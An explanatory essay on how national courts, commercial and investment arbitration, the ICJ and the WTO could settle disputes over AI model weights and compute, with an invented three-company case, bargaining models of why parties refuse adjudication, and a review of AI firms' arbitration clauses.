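# Courts and arbitration in disputes over who owns AI models and controls computing power

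## What the disputes are about and who could decide them

A frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy, and running it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Companies, investors, customers and governments quarrel over all of this, and people describe these different quarrels as disputes over "who controls the AI". Many end when the parties strike a bargain or one side gives way. In others, the parties turn to third-party settlement, which is any procedure in which someone other than the parties decides. Adjudication is decision by a standing court, national or international. Arbitration is binding decision by a tribunal whose authority rests on the parties' consent, given in a contract or a treaty. The tribunal's decision is called an award.

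In *AI's industrial revolution*, the law firm Freshfields predicted that 2026 would bring more arbitrations over disputes that combine technology, trade and geopolitics. Freshfields sells advice on arbitration, so its forecast calls for some caution, but its reasoning is sound enough: chip plants, data centres and power stations tie companies together for years, at great expense, while governments keep changing the rules.

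### The things in dispute

Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Research methods are a separate asset that includes the training recipes, the choice of data and the record of what failed. An engineer who changes employers can take much of this knowledge along without taking a file. A licence lets a customer use a model within limits, so two parties can agree on who owns the model and still dispute what the customer may do with it. Parties can also fight over control of the company that owns the model. Whoever wins the board or the voting shares also gains control of the weights and methods, without having to claim either separately.

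Compute usually means the chips, data-centre capacity and power used to train and run models. Chips are goods, so a court officer can seize them and a customs officer can stop them. Data-centre capacity is mostly a service, the right to use a number of machines for a set period, and nobody can return time that has already passed. A government can also forbid a company to export chips or rent them to foreign customers without a permit, even if the company has a valid contract.

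One company can own a model while a second holds its weights and a third controls the computing power, as in this invented case. Alder, an investment company in London, buys all the rights in a model from a bankrupt laboratory. The only working copy of the weights is held by Birch, a software firm in Singapore that used to run the model for the laboratory's customers. Birch has no data centre and rents machines from Cedar, in Malaysia.

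Birch now refuses to hand over the weights until someone pays the laboratory's old bills. A ruling that Alder owns the model would settle very little, since Birch never denied it. Alder needs the file, and then it needs machines. Cedar could stop the model within minutes by cutting Birch off, though Cedar has no claim to the model and no contract with Alder. If the United States withdraws its permission for Cedar to use American chips, the model stops for everyone, and no judge in London or Singapore can restart it. (Even "owns" is loose here. Rights in a model are usually a bundle of trade secrets, contract rights and copyright in code, and whether copyright covers the weights themselves remains unsettled.)

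### The forums

Six kinds of forum could hear some part of such a dispute.

| Forum | Who may bring a case | Source of authority | Appeal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National court | Anyone with a claim under that country's law | The state | Yes, to a higher court | Fines, seizure of assets, punishment for disobedience |
| Commercial arbitration | A party to the arbitration agreement | A contract | As a rule none on the merits; courts can set an award aside on narrow grounds | National courts, under the New York Convention |
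| Expert determination | A party to the contract that names the expert | A contract | Usually none; courts step in for fraud or if the expert answered the wrong question | A claim for breach of contract |
| Investment treaty arbitration | A foreign investor, against the host state | A treaty between the host state and the investor's home state | None; annulment or setting aside on narrow grounds | National courts, against state assets that immunity does not protect |
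| International Court of Justice | A state, against another state | The consent of both states | None | The UN Security Council |
| World Trade Organization panel | A member, against another member | Membership | On paper, to an Appellate Body that has no members | Trade retaliation that the organization authorizes |

Only the national court can hear a case without the defendant's agreement. If Alder sues Birch in Singapore and Birch ignores the summons, the court can decide in Birch's absence, freeze its bank accounts and punish directors who disobey. It has this power because Birch operates in a territory where one government makes the law and commands the police. National courts can also order interim measures, which determine what the parties may do until the final decision.

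That power is weaker abroad. A Singaporean judgment binds Cedar in practice only if a Malaysian court gives effect to it, and far fewer states have joined any treaty on court judgments than have joined the treaty on arbitral awards. State immunity also prevents one state's courts from trying another state, with an exception chiefly for its commercial dealings. A company can sue its own government at home, as far as that government's law allows.

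### Arbitration and the New York Convention

Companies from different countries often put an arbitration clause in their contracts, partly because arbitration hearings are usually private and partly because an arbitration award is easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment. Awards are easier to enforce because of a treaty known as the New York Convention (Centre for International Law, *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, 1958). UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, counts 172 parties to the treaty, including the United States and China.

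The Convention gives national courts two duties. Under Article II, if one party to a written arbitration agreement goes to court and the other objects, the court must refer them to arbitration unless it finds the agreement void, inoperative or impossible to perform. Under Article III, courts must treat foreign awards as binding and enforce them, without imposing substantially more onerous conditions than they do for domestic awards. UNCITRAL describes this equal treatment as the Convention's principal aim.

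Article V lists the only reasons a court may refuse to enforce an award. The losing party may prove that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that it had no proper notice or no chance to present its case, that the tribunal decided something outside the matter put to it, that the tribunal's make-up or procedure broke the agreement, or that the award is not yet binding or has been annulled or suspended by a competent court. The enforcing court may also refuse if its own law does not allow the subject to be arbitrated, or if enforcement would offend its public policy. It may not refuse merely because the tribunal made a mistake, such as misreading the contract or miscounting the chips.

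The public-policy ground for refusing enforcement will probably matter most in AI disputes. If a tribunal ordered a supplier to deliver chips that its government forbids it to export, a court in the supplier's country would very likely decline to enforce the order. An award of money for the missing chips would be more likely to be enforced, especially in a third country where the supplier keeps assets.

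The United States and China both limit the Convention to awards made in another member state and to relationships that their own law considers commercial. A contract for cloud capacity easily counts as commercial, but a government order about who may use a model probably doesn't. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is not on UNCITRAL's list of member states, so anyone enforcing an award there depends on Taiwan's own arbitration law.

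Consent also limits whom a tribunal can bind. If the rights that Alder bought came with an arbitration clause binding Birch, a tribunal could order Birch to release the weights. It normally couldn't order Cedar to do anything, because Cedar never signed the clause.

Expert determination is narrower. The parties agree that a named expert or panel will decide one defined factual or technical question, such as whether Cedar supplied ten thousand working chips in March. It can be quick, with no hearing. But the decision binds the parties only as a term of their contract, and the New York Convention generally doesn't cover it because it isn't an arbitral award. If the loser won't accept the decision, the winner has to start a lawsuit or an arbitration to enforce it.

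Investment treaty arbitration lets a foreign investor bring a claim against a state. In the treaty, the host state makes a standing offer to arbitrate with investors from the other country, and the investor accepts by filing. The state then can't use immunity to avoid the arbitration, but it can still claim immunity when the winner tries to seize government property. Many cases run under the ICSID Convention, a 1965 treaty that requires member states to treat the money part of an award as a final judgment of their own courts. The usual remedy is money, so an investor who loses a data centre to a government should expect compensation rather than its return. An investor whose home state has no suitable treaty with the host can't bring such a claim. Freshfields therefore advises clients to structure data-centre and chip-plant investments so that a treaty covers them, which they have to do before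 the trouble starts.

### Why states have to consent

No government has authority over states the way Singapore's government has authority over Birch. The International Court of Justice's handbook (2019) treats it as a fundamental principle that an international tribunal's jurisdiction ultimately depends on the consent of the states concerned. The *1945 Statute of the International Court of Justice* (Centre for International Law, 1945), which contains the court's founding rules, allows only states to appear before the court. An AI company with a grievance against a foreign government must therefore persuade its own government to take up the claim, and that government may refuse.

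States can consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in several ways. Two states can agree to send an existing dispute to the Court. They can also sign a treaty that sends disputes under it to the Court, which has put the number of such treaties at around 400. Or a state can declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same. *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) reports that 75 states have made this declaration, most recently Iceland. Neither the United States nor China was on the Court's list of these states in December 2018.

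These declarations are weaker than the phrase "compulsory jurisdiction" suggests. Of the 73 in force in 2018, 55 carried reservations, and either side in a case can rely on the other's reservations. Fifteen other states had withdrawn their declarations, nine of them after another state had sued them. Canada kept its declaration but narrowed it sharply in August 2023, and now requires at least six months' written notice before a case, which is long enough to amend the declaration again. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, calls these changes an effective withdrawal.

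Once the Court has jurisdiction, Articles 41, 59 and 60 of its Statute provide that it can order interim measures, that its decision binds only the parties to that case, and that nobody can appeal. It may also seat technical experts beside the judges, without a vote, which would suit a dispute about chips or model capabilities, though as of the 2019 handbook it had never done so.

The Court's weak point is enforcement. If a state ignores a judgment, the other side can ask the Security Council to act, but Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025) report in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* that the Council has never done so. They name the veto of the five permanent members as a likely reason. The United States vetoed a draft resolution, listed by Security Council Report as *S/18428*, that called for compliance with the judgment Nicaragua had won against it. Garay and colleagues find that compliance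 with the Court's judgments remains strong overall, but that states have largely ignored its interim orders in three recent cases, those against Myanmar, Russia and Israel. A dispute between great powers over frontier AI would resemble those cases more than an ordinary border dispute.

States consent to the dispute rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) once, when they join. Teaching material from the WTO Chairs Programme (2024) explains that members must accept nearly all of the organization's agreements as a package, including the rules on disputes. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, sets up panels, adopts their reports and monitors compliance. A defendant can delay a panel but can't veto it. Companies have no standing here either, but Taiwan, which cannot go to the International Court of Justice, is a WTO member in its own right.

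After a WTO panel reports, either side may appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI), recounts how retiring members were not replaced until the body could no longer hear appeals, in December 2019. The last member left a year later. On 23 June 2026 the United States blocked a request by 130 WTO members to fill the seats, for the 98th time by the count of Kanth (2026), in *Trade*. A losing party can therefore keep a panel report from becoming binding by appealing to a body that has no members. The United States did this after a panel ruled against credits under its Inflation Reduction Act, and the South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, describes the ruling as sent "into a legal void". Some WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves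 under an interim arrangement, the MPIA, which the United States has not joined.

### Why returning weights is not like returning a building

When a court orders an occupier out of a building, an officer changes the locks and the owner takes possession. Anyone walking past can check that the occupier has gone. An order to return a model's weights gives the owner possession but doesn't ensure that the other party has lost it, because Birch can send Alder a perfect copy and keep another. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

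Ordering Birch to return the weights is therefore not enough. The court also has to forbid Birch to use them, and make it delete every copy, including backups, and name everyone who received one. There is precedent for requiring deletion in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company, which had to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. Deletion is hard to verify, because inspecting Birch's servers can't rule out a copy on a drive elsewhere. The court has to rely on sworn statements and the threat of punishment, and the threat works only on people the court can reach.

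The problem is worse if Birch used the model's answers to train a new one. The new model would contain none of the original numbers, so comparing the files might show nothing. Research methods are an even harder case, because a court cannot make an engineer forget them. It can only bar her from certain work for a time or award damages.

Compute is much more like the building, because a data centre stays where it is and a court in Malaysia can order Cedar to stop serving Birch. If Alder mainly fears that Birch will sell the model to thousands of customers, an order against Cedar may protect it better than any promise to delete the model, because selling at that scale takes a lot of machines. The order protects Alder much less against quiet use, because a single server with eight recent high-memory chips can hold a trillion-parameter model, and a rival or a foreign government can obtain one.

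Timing matters more in disputes over model weights than in disputes over land. The owner of a building can wait three years for judgment and still get the building, but weights can be copied in the meantime. An order on the first day that forbids copying and moves the file to a neutral custodian may matter more than everything the court decides later.

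## Why a party may refuse to let a third party decide

Outside national courts, a party can usually choose whether to let a third party decide a dispute, either when the dispute arises or earlier, when it decides whether to sign an arbitration clause. A party with this choice should submit the dispute to a third party if it expects to do better under the ruling than by refusing. If it refuses, it can continue negotiating, keep what it already holds, take the asset by force or stealth, or wait.

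### The condition for submitting

Let p be the chance that a party gives itself of winning. Let u stand for utility, meaning how much an outcome matters to that party, which need not rise in step with the money. After subtracting legal costs from the outcomes on the left, the party submits if

p × u(winning) + (1 − p) × u(losing) > u(refusing)

Suppose two parties have equal chances of winning an asset worth 100, and each party's utility is the square root of the amount it receives. The square root is a common way to express that the first 50 matters more than the second 50. Under a winner-takes-all ruling, each party has an equal chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5. A certain 25 also has a utility of 5, so each party should value the ruling at 25, even though its average payout is 50. An even split would give each party 50 for sure.

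The example overstates how much a rich party fears losing. If a company owns another 900, it ends up with either 1,000 or 900, and by the same formula the ruling is worth just over 49 to it. A large technology company can therefore treat a lawsuit over one model as almost a fair bet. A start-up that owns only the model has more reason to refuse a third party's ruling or accept a low settlement, even if its lawyers give it the same odds.

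Possession changes the right side of the condition. Suppose Birch can go on using the disputed model, but cautious customers stay away while the dispute lasts, so the model is worth 60 to Birch instead of 100. Birch thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning outright. Submitting to a ruling would therefore give it an expected utility of 7, the same as a certain 49. That is less than the 60 it already has, so it refuses even though it expects to win. It would submit only if it thought its chance of winning was more than 77 per cent. If the dispute didn't put off any customers, Birch would have 100 without a ruling and would refuse unless it was certain to win.

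Alder holds nothing, so it gains from any ruling it has some chance of winning. A claimant who keeps proposing arbitration and a possessor who keeps declining it may therefore agree about who has the better legal case. Both would still do better with a deal. If a settlement brings the customers back, Birch can pay Alder 30 and keep 70, which is more than 60. Alder's 30 is more than the certain 9 that a 30 per cent chance of winning should be worth to it.

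Governments weigh legal costs differently from companies. *Politics, Markets, and Dispute Resolution*, a paper on disputes between private and public parties, notes that officials can't keep the legal fees that a settlement saves, and that a trial may be a kind of investment for them. A company that offers to settle with a ministry because a trial would be expensive may therefore be appealing to a motive the ministry doesn't have.

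### When both sides expect to win

Now suppose that Alder and Birch each put their own chance of winning at 80 per cent. They can't both be right, but neither will find out before the judgment. Each values the ruling at 64, and no division of 100 gives both of them that much, so at least one will prefer a ruling to any given settlement. With square-root utility, this happens once both rate their chances above about 71 per cent. For parties who don't mind risk, the threshold is 50 per cent plus a margin for legal costs.

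Parties go to court when they are optimistic about the ruling, but they stay away if they are optimistic about what they can get without a judge. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives an example in which two states bargain over $100 and either can go to war instead of making a deal. War costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything, so it is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives each state more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. But if each state is certain that it would win, war looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Two AI developers who are each sure of winning a technical race would have the same reason to reject a settlement, and they would also reject a ruling that gave them even odds.

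Fearon thinks honest miscalculation explains little on its own, because two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same odds. A disagreement therefore requires private information. The parties could in principle share it, but often they don't, because each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

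An AI company can face the same difficulty. It may know that its next model will make the disputed one obsolete, but if it says so, its opponent will probably think it is bluffing, and proving the claim would mean revealing information the company wants to keep secret.

More information doesn't always make a settlement more likely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the example of Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more and more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. Documents that a court forces a company to disclose could also make a settlement less likely if they convince the other side that the company will break any agreement it signs.

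### Stakes that cannot be split

Some disputes seem to allow only a winner and a loser. Fearon mentions the quarrel over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold, and which led to the Franco-Prussian War. Rational leaders might fight if no possible settlement gives both sides at least what they expect from fighting.

Fearon accepts this logic but thinks it rarely applies, because the side that gets the throne can pay the other side or give way on something else. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. When leaders do none of this, Fearon suspects the reason is domestic politics rather than the nature of the stake. People at home would not have accepted two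 kings who alternated every few years, because this would have broken too many conventions.

Powell argues that indivisible stakes never explain a war by themselves. Suppose two states have even chances in a war over a territory worth 100, and the war would destroy a fifth of its value. War is worth 40 to each state, while a coin toss for the undamaged territory is worth 50. The coin toss is better even if nobody can divide the territory, and even for a leader who enjoys gambling, because it offers the same odds without the destruction. But the loser of the toss may refuse to hand over the territory.

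A winner-takes-all ruling is much like Powell's coin toss, at least for parties who can't predict the judges. Powell himself compares the toss to binding arbitration. Parties to a contract dispute will prefer arbitration to an expensive lawsuit if their chances are roughly the same in both and the loser can't ignore the award or start again in court. For parties who dislike risk, an all-or-nothing ruling is worse than an even split but still better than an all-or-nothing fight with the same odds. If they fight anyway, the more likely reason is that they don't trust each other to obey the ruling.

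Most of what is at stake in AI disputes is easier to divide than a throne. Two companies can run the same weights, with one paying the other a royalty, and they can share a data centre by the hour. They can't both have exclusive use of a model, but money can usually compensate a company for giving up exclusivity, because it wanted exclusivity in order to make money. But no sum may be enough for a government that wants to be the only one with a military capability, partly because its rival could later use the capability to take the money back.

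### Promises that a stronger party would break

A commitment problem arises when both parties prefer a deal to a fight, but at least one will have a reason to break the deal and nobody can stop it from doing so. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on a truce.

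An advantage in striking first can rule out every stable deal. Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of getting an asset worth 100 if it strikes first, but only 30 per cent if B does, and a fight costs each side 20. Striking first is then worth 60 to A and 50 to B, so no split of the 100 can give both enough to hold back. Fearon doubts that this alone often starts wars, because the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks it more often narrows the range of workable deals and so makes other problems worse.

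Model weights are easy to copy, so whoever moves first has a similar advantage. Alder may do better to ask a judge for an order, without warning Birch, before it proposes talks. If Birch expects this, it has a reason to copy the weights now.

Power can also shift slowly, over years. Suppose two states dispute a territory, and the rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have a 60 per cent chance from next year on. War would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. If the declining state fights now, it expects 56 per cent of the original value, which is a 70 per cent chance of the remaining four fifths. If it waits, the rising state can demand 48 per cent, because that is what a war would then be worth to it, and the declining state keeps 52 per cent. A declining state that cares mostly about the long run will fight now. The rising state would willingly promise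 to ask for less next year, but both sides know it would have no reason to keep the promise.

Powell's general condition, with party 1 as the rising side, is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what each party can secure for itself by using its power, at a time t or one period later. B is the total value of what there is to divide, now and in future, and δ is the weight that the parties give to the next period compared with the present one. The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side measures how much value the parties preserve by not fighting. When the left side is bigger, bargaining breaks down, even though both parties know everything about each other. In the territorial example, if the parties are very patient, this happens when the change in the odds, multiplied by the share of the value that survives a war, is more than the share that the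 war destroys. Here 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If the odds had moved only from 30 to 50 per cent, the result would have been 0.16 and the parties would have stayed at peace.

A third party can solve this problem only if it can still make the rising side keep its promise once that side has become strong. A national court can often hold a company to its promise because the company will still be under its jurisdiction next year. An international tribunal can rule on a border today, but it can't stop a state that has grown much stronger from reopening the question in five years. By this reasoning, two companies should be far more willing to accept arbitration than two rival powers.

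### A lead that grows during the case

Fearon and Powell's argument about shifting power applies to AI if a lead grows quickly while a case is running, though neither wrote about AI. An invented example shows how this can affect a ruling. Suppose Alder also develops models, and we can measure a model's capability on a single scale. The disputed model scores 110, and Alder's own best model scores 100. Birch uses the disputed model to speed up its research and improves by 10 per cent a month, while Alder improves by 5 per cent.

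| Months after filing | Disputed model | Birch's best model | Alder's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 6 | 110 | 195 | 134 |
| 12 | 110 | 345 | 180 |
| 18 | 110 | 612 | 241 |

After two months Alder has a model as good as the one it's suing for. If the tribunal orders Birch to hand over the disputed model after eighteen months, Alder receives a model less than half as capable as the one it has by then. Alder gains nothing from winning, and Birch's lead has grown from 10 per cent to more than 150 per cent.

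The tribunal could try to give Alder the newest model instead. Birch would object that most of it is Birch's own work, and an arbitration clause written for the old model might not cover it. Damages would help if somebody could put a price on an eighteen-month lead and Birch could pay it. The simplest remedy is an interim order on the first day forbidding Birch to use the disputed model. If Birch then improves at Alder's pace, the lead stays at 10 per cent. For the same reason, Birch may fight the interim order harder than the arbitration itself.

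A party that is pulling ahead doesn't need to refuse to let a third party decide, because it can agree to a slow procedure, ask for extensions and keep working. The party that is falling behind has more reason to refuse, unless the procedure is fast or starts with a freeze.

How far this applies to AI disputes depends on whether a lead in AI grows over time. The winner-takes-all view of AI rests on three assumptions: better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, rivals can't copy the results, and a lead turns into economic or military power before anybody can react. If all three hold, the leader could eventually ignore its rivals and any judge.

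Followers often improve faster than leaders, which counts against this picture. They can hire the leader's engineers, train on its models' answers or steal the weights, and they don't have to repeat its failed experiments. In the example, if Birch improves by 8 per cent a month and Alder, by copying, improves by 10 per cent, Alder catches up within six months. A leader also needs chips and power to use its lead, and others may control those. For an ordinary commercial dispute, these objections seem stronger to me than the three assumptions together, because a company that loses one model can usually license or build another.

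A government may act on the winner-takes-all view even if it thinks that view is probably wrong. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that losing a ruling would leave it permanently behind, and values that harm at fifty times the disputed asset. Its expected loss from losing the ruling is then five times what the asset is worth. It would refuse to let a third party decide, even with a good legal case, unless the parties had limited in advance how much either side could lose.

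### Secrecy, judges, precedent and control

A party may refuse for reasons that have little to do with its chance of winning, such as the need to protect secrets. Arbitration usually keeps the public out, but the opponent still hears the evidence. If Alder wants to prove that Birch trained a new model on the old one's answers, it may have to explain how it detects such copying, and Birch will learn how to hide it next time. A government has the same problem if it must reveal how it found out about a rival's data centre, and it also risks exposing a spy.

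Parties may also distrust the judges. Posner and Yoo (2004) argue in *A Theory of International Adjudication* that international tribunals are least effective when they are independent. They call a tribunal independent if it is a permanent court whose judges serve fixed terms and can hear certain disputes without fresh consent. States have more influence over a tribunal that they set up for one case. Critics reply that states create independent courts because independence makes their promises more believable, and that states still have political and legal ways to restrain the judges. Both arguments could be right about different states. An independent court helps a state that wants others to trust its promises, but a state that mainly wants to keep its options open would rather choose its own arbitrators or have none.

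Even unbiased judges are hard to predict. The Carter Center's *Solving Territorial Conflicts* describes the outcome of court cases over borders as unpredictable, and says that political leaders are often unwilling to risk losing territory. Rulings on frontier AI would probably be even harder to predict, because judges would have fewer equivalents of the old treaties, maps and earlier judgments they can consult in border cases.

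Losing a small case can set an expensive precedent. Suppose a developer has fifty customers with identical contracts, and one of them claims 10. The developer has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so its expected loss in that case is 2. But if losing would lead the other forty-nine to make the same claim, the developer could owe 500, and its expected loss is 100. It would do better to pay the first customer the full 10 and keep the settlement confidential. However, giving in can also encourage more claims. Fearon describes states that fight over something of little value because a concession would encourage other opponents. Similarly, a developer that expects other customers to hear of the settlement and make claims may prefer a public ruling.

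A party may also refuse because it would lose control over the outcome. A negotiator can reject a bad term, ask for something in return or leave the talks, but someone who has submitted to a judge can do none of these. Karen Alter and her co-authors warn that "judicialization", the process by which courts and judges come to dominate politics and policy-making, can reduce the sovereignty of states and the freedom of their leaders. The Carter Center adds that politicians are nervous about finality. A ruling that lasts thirty years is worth more to the winner than one that lasts two, and is more frightening to a party that might lose.

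Weak enforcement can discourage both sides from submitting to a third party, for different reasons. If a claimant has a 60 per cent chance of winning and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the loser will obey, it has only a 30 per cent chance of getting anything. The case may not be worth the legal fees. A defendant that doesn't intend to obey could submit and then ignore a ruling against it, but it has little reason to, since publicly defying a ruling may look worse than refusing to submit.

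Guzman (2002), in *The Cost of Credibility*, uses a loss of this kind to explain why most treaties contain no compulsory dispute clause. Such a clause makes a violation worse for the party that commits it, so the parties are more likely to comply and can trust each other more. But if a violation happens anyway, the clause leaves the parties jointly worse off than they would be without it. Suppose a treaty is worth 100 to its parties jointly if they keep it and nothing if someone breaks it. Without a clause, they keep it 80 per cent of the time, so its expected value is 80. If a clause raises compliance to 90 per cent but makes them jointly lose 40 after each violation, the expected value rises to 86, and they should include the clause. If it raises compliance only to 82 per cent, the expected value falls to about 75, and they should leave it out. A follow-up, Guzman (2003), treats dispute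 clauses as one tool among several, alongside monitoring and the choice of a formal treaty over a looser agreement.

Born (2012) rejects as flawed and incomplete the common claim that international tribunals can't issue enforceable decisions or hear a case without fresh consent. His objection has merit for companies, because national courts enforce commercial awards under the New York Convention. It is much weaker when one government has won a case against another and needs it to change its behaviour.

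### What the data on states show

States rarely accept binding settlement of their territorial disputes. *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (Allee and Huth, 2006) uses a dataset of 1,490 rounds of talks in 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995. Only 30 of these rounds, or 2 per cent, led the parties to seek a ruling from a court or an arbitral tribunal.

Allee and Huth argue that leaders choose a legal ruling over talks for political cover. Leaders have to answer at home for land they voluntarily give up in a negotiation, but if they lose it in court, they can say that the judges required it. Using a multivariate analysis, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, Allee and Huth found that leaders were more likely to choose a ruling when they were highly accountable to domestic opponents, and also when the dispute mattered a great deal to the public.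 Thirty cases aren't many, so a few unusual ones could have affected the result. Still, the mechanism makes sense, and it means that a leader may prefer a ruling to a settlement that gives the country slightly more.

In a second article, published in 2006, Allee and Huth compare the political cover explanation with a realist one and a legal one. They note that governments resolved dozens of territorial disputes through arbitration or adjudication during the twentieth century.

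States seldom use binding procedures to settle claims to land, sea areas and rivers, despite evidence that these procedures are very effective at ending such conflicts. In *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management*, Gent and Shannon (2011) argue that this is because states want to keep control of the decision. How much they want it depends on how important the issue is, what alternatives they have and how earlier negotiations went. Gent and Shannon analysed attempts to settle these claims and found that states with a greater need for control were less likely to use binding procedures.

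Importance makes a ruling more likely in Allee and Huth's work and less likely in Gent and Shannon's. The two findings may be compatible if importance means different things. A barren island can excite voters without being worth much, and their government may want a court to take the blame. An oil field or a strategic strait matters to the government itself, which can't risk losing it. If this is right, a government might let judges decide a popular quarrel over who owns a national AI company, but not who may use its most capable model for defence. This is a guess, since none of these data concern AI.

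In a later article, *Bargaining power and the arbitration and adjudication of territorial claims*, Gent and Shannon (2014) model the choice of a legal procedure as part of bargaining under the threat of war. They find that arbitration and adjudication can help keep the bargaining from breaking down. This fits Powell's point that a binding lottery is better than a fight with the same odds, but it does not explain what makes the lottery binding.

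Domestic politics also affects whether governments take trade disputes to court. The political scientist Christina Davis studied cases at the World Trade Organization and found that democracies use its dispute system most, both as complainants and as defendants. She argues that elected governments face pressure from industries that want a public lawsuit rather than a quiet settlement, and that filing a case lets a government show resolve and get a better deal. If she is right, many governments file cases to improve their position in negotiations, so the number of cases filed is weak evidence of how many governments would accept a ruling against them.

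A state with a strong legal case may refuse to go to court because it can get most of what it wants by negotiating, without the risk of losing. Huth, Croco and Appel (2013) studied negotiated settlements of territorial disputes since 1945 in *Bringing Law to the Table*. They argue that when the legal principles are clear and one state has the stronger claim, the law gives both sides an obvious point to agree on, and the state with the better claim gets better terms. The law can't yet help in this way in AI disputes where it is unclear, for instance on whether copyright protects model weights.

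Counting court cases misses the proposals that one side turned down. *The Peaceful Resolution of Territorial Disputes dataset, 1945–2015* records every proposal for a peaceful settlement, whether or not anything came of it, for each disputing state in each year. The territorial data from the Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) project include 191 claims between pairs of states. These claims gave rise to 205 militarized disputes and 1,004 attempts at peaceful settlement, ranging from ordinary negotiations and mediation to arbitration and court cases.

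In a thesis on how states choose their methods of settlement, Nadav Prawer combined data analysis with historical records and concluded that the data don't support the usual ways of explaining and predicting that choice. He recommends that states agree on a method before a dispute begins, preferably in treaties with very many members. This also makes sense in theory, because before a dispute starts, neither side knows who will be in possession or have the stronger case, so both have less reason to refuse.

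Companies can do the same in their contracts, and the wording may affect how they handle later disputes. Lumineau and Malhotra, in *How Contract Structure Shapes Inter-Firm Dispute Resolution*, studied more than 150,000 pages of documents from 102 business disputes. They found that the amount of detail in a contract affected whether the companies argued about their rights or negotiated over their interests, and that the two approaches had different costs.

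## Contracts for models and computing power

Some AI companies already agree in advance on how to resolve disputes, at least with their ordinary business customers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both include arbitration clauses in the standard terms that a business accepts when it signs up to use their models.

### What the standard terms require

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the customer and the company must resolve any dispute "through final and binding arbitration", even if it arose before they signed. The version dated 1 January 2026 contains the same sentence, according to *Mandatory binding arbitration for all Disputes*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, impose much the same duty.

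| | OpenAI (2025 version) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Informal talks first | 60 days | 45 days |
| Who decides | One arbitrator, through National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), a US provider | One arbitrator, under the rules of JAMS, another US provider, or under UNCITRAL's rules for European customers |
| Place | San Francisco or another agreed place, or by phone, video or written submissions | San Francisco, or Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |
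| What can still go to court | Small claims, and orders to stop abuse of the service or infringement of intellectual property | Requests for equitable relief |
| Usual limit on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |

The 2026 version of OpenAI's terms still names NAM, as ConductAtlas records.

Equitable relief is an order to do something or stop doing it, rather than to pay money. Anthropic's terms allow either side to ask a court for equitable relief. OpenAI's terms allow this in fewer cases, mostly those in which OpenAI would be accusing a customer of something. A customer that wants a judge to preserve its access would have trouble fitting its request into those cases.

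The limits on damages help explain why a developer wants access to the courts. Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $1 million a year and uses Claude's answers to train a competing model, which the terms forbid. The terms exclude lost profits and limit other damages to a year's fees, so an arbitrator who followed them could award Anthropic $1 million at most, however much the new model was worth. The limit applies only as far as the law allows, and a deliberate wrongdoer might not be able to rely on it. Still, an order to stop using the model would probably be worth far more to Anthropic than the damages. OpenAI's limits differ in that they don't protect a party guilty of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

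Anthropic can end a customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, but the parties must spend 45 days on informal talks before either can start arbitration. A customer that objected the day it received notice would therefore lose access about two weeks before it could file. It could ask a court for an urgent order, but it would have to identify a promise that Anthropic had broken, and ending the contract with proper notice doesn't break any.

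These clauses apply to customers that accept the standard terms. OpenAI typically uses custom contracts with large partners, according to its *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). Companies rarely publish such contracts, although Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that an expert panel would decide one question between them. Even OpenAI's standard agreement bars both sides from making public statements about it without permission. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often AI companies actually arbitrate, even though many of their customers have agreed to do so.

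### What companies gain and give up

The main argument for arbitration in AI disputes is that it protects secrets. The law firm Goodwin, in *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026), warns that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand training data, model designs and algorithms, and that US courts have shown little sympathy for companies that object. In one case, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over a training dataset despite its argument that the data were commercially sensitive and hard to extract. But the court ordered the data kept under seal, so OpenAI did not have to make them public. Goodwin has an interest in promoting arbitration because it advises companies on arbitration clauses.

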